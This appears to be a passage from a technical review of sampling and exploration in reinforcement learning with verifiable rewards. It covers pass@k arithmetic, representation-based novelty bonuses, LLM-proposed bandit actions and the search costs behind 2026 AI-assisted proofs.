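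*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If p is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, a small change in p changes pass@k in proportion to k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, this factor is about 198 when p = 0.001 and less than a billionth when p = 0.1. More training on the easier problem therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

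### Rewarding novel answers

Ordinary training on verifiable rewards mainly changes how often a model gives answers it already produces, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Tuyls, Foster and colleagues tested whether a model could do better by looking for answers that differ from those it has already produced, in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (October 2025).

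They describe each answer by the average of the model's last-layer activations over all its tokens, reduced to 512 numbers by a random projection. If h is this list of numbers, the answer's novelty is

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparison answers and λ is a constant. This is the square of the uncertainty bonus in LinUCB, up to scaling.

At test time, the method draws a large pool of answers, picks k of them one by one, each time taking the most novel relative to those already picked, and sends only these k to the checker. Tuyls and colleagues measured efficiency by how many answers the checker had to score before it found a correct one. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method was more than 50 per cent more efficient than random selection on two sets of mathematical problems, a programming test and a number puzzle. It helped most on hard questions.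 The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations are a poor guide to which answers really differ. The method also failed to help when a high sampling temperature filled the pool with incoherent answers, which look novel but aren't useful.

Like SpannerSampling, this method reduces reward queries but not sampling calls, because it must still draw the whole pool. It also cannot find a right answer that the pool does not contain. It is useful when checking an answer takes much more resources than drawing one. In a test on protein sequences, which used computer predictions instead of laboratory work, the average number of checks before a success fell from 240 to 6.7.

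In training, Tuyls and colleagues instead added the bonus to each answer's score in GRPO, calculating it by comparing the answer with the others in its group. If λ is small, an answer unlike the others has a bonus close to 1, while each of m identical answers has a bonus of about 1/m. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, but with the bonus, such a group can push the model towards its more unusual answers. This might eventually lead the model to a right answer, although the bonus also rewards unusual mistakes.

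On AIME 2024, the trained seven-billion-parameter model needed 80 draws per problem to match what a model trained with ordinary GRPO achieved with 256. It also matched or exceeded the base model's results on the three benchmarks when both had many draws per problem. Its answers were less likely under the base model than the GRPO-trained model's answers were, which suggests that training did more than concentrate the model on answers that were already likely. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the bonus doesn't take into account answers from earlier groups.

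Unlike filtering a pool, changing the model in this way has a lasting benefit, because later draws from the trained model produce useful answers more often, even without a large pool or a filter.

### Letting the model propose the actions

A language model can also shorten the list of actions for an ordinary bandit algorithm. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) asked models to suggest a few candidate actions and then ran UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, on those candidates for 1,000 rounds.

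In one task, the actions were 1,682 films and the rewards came from one user's ratings. √(KT) is about 1,300 with all the films, which exceeds the number of rounds, T, but only 100 with ten films. Averaged over 943 users, ten films suggested by Mistral-7B led to a total reward of 735, compared with 672 for Qwen-2.5 and 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, the two models reached 675 and 678, and one random film from each genre gave 617.

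They also tried tasks in which the possible actions were all titles for a research paper or all answers to a philosophical question. The reward was the action's similarity to a hidden target, as measured by a text-embedding model. For the philosophical questions, language models' suggestions averaged rewards of about 0.5 to 0.6, while random points in the embedding space stayed below 0.1.

The models were worse at using data. Linear regression was generally better at choosing the best action from a history of contexts and rewards, even on a text-based task where the true rewards were not linear. Harris and Slivkins tested models up to GPT-5.2, so newer ones may do better. For the models they tested, it worked best to have the language model propose actions and a simple algorithm track the rewards.

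However, the model made its suggestions before it had any reward data. UCB1 can correct an overrated suggestion by trying it, but it cannot find a good action that the model left out.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

The 3-SAT algorithms that AI discovered in October 2026, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, go far beyond any result in the pass@k studies. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a 76,000-line version. With ten tokens per line and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^3,800,000 possible texts of that length.

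A search that treated these texts as unrelated actions could not have found the proof. A strong model narrows the search by giving almost all of these texts practically no probability, and a proof checker helps further by testing each lemma separately. If a proof needs 100 lemmas and the model proves each one with probability 1/100 per attempt, the probability of writing the whole proof correctly in one draw is 10⁻²⁰⁰, but proving the lemmas one at a time takes about 10,000 attempts on average.

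These results are strong evidence that a good model with a reliable checker can search an enormous space, but weaker evidence about what sampling alone can do. Alpöge guided much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proof checkers can also report where a proof fails, which is more informative than a single score. Human guidance cannot explain every case, since Anthropic reports that its model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input. But that result does not show whether the base model could have found the algorithm before further training.

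Developers have disclosed little about how many answers their systems sampled. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives more detail, putting the effort behind an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, at 60 hours and about $100,000.

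At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, $100,000 would pay for a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. If the attempts were independent and one succeeded, the chance of success per attempt was probably not far below one in a million. The pass@k studies described here use at most 4,096 draws per problem, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance per draw would fail on all 4,096 draws 99.6 per cent of the time. A problem that a model never solves in such a study may therefore still be solvable with a much larger search.
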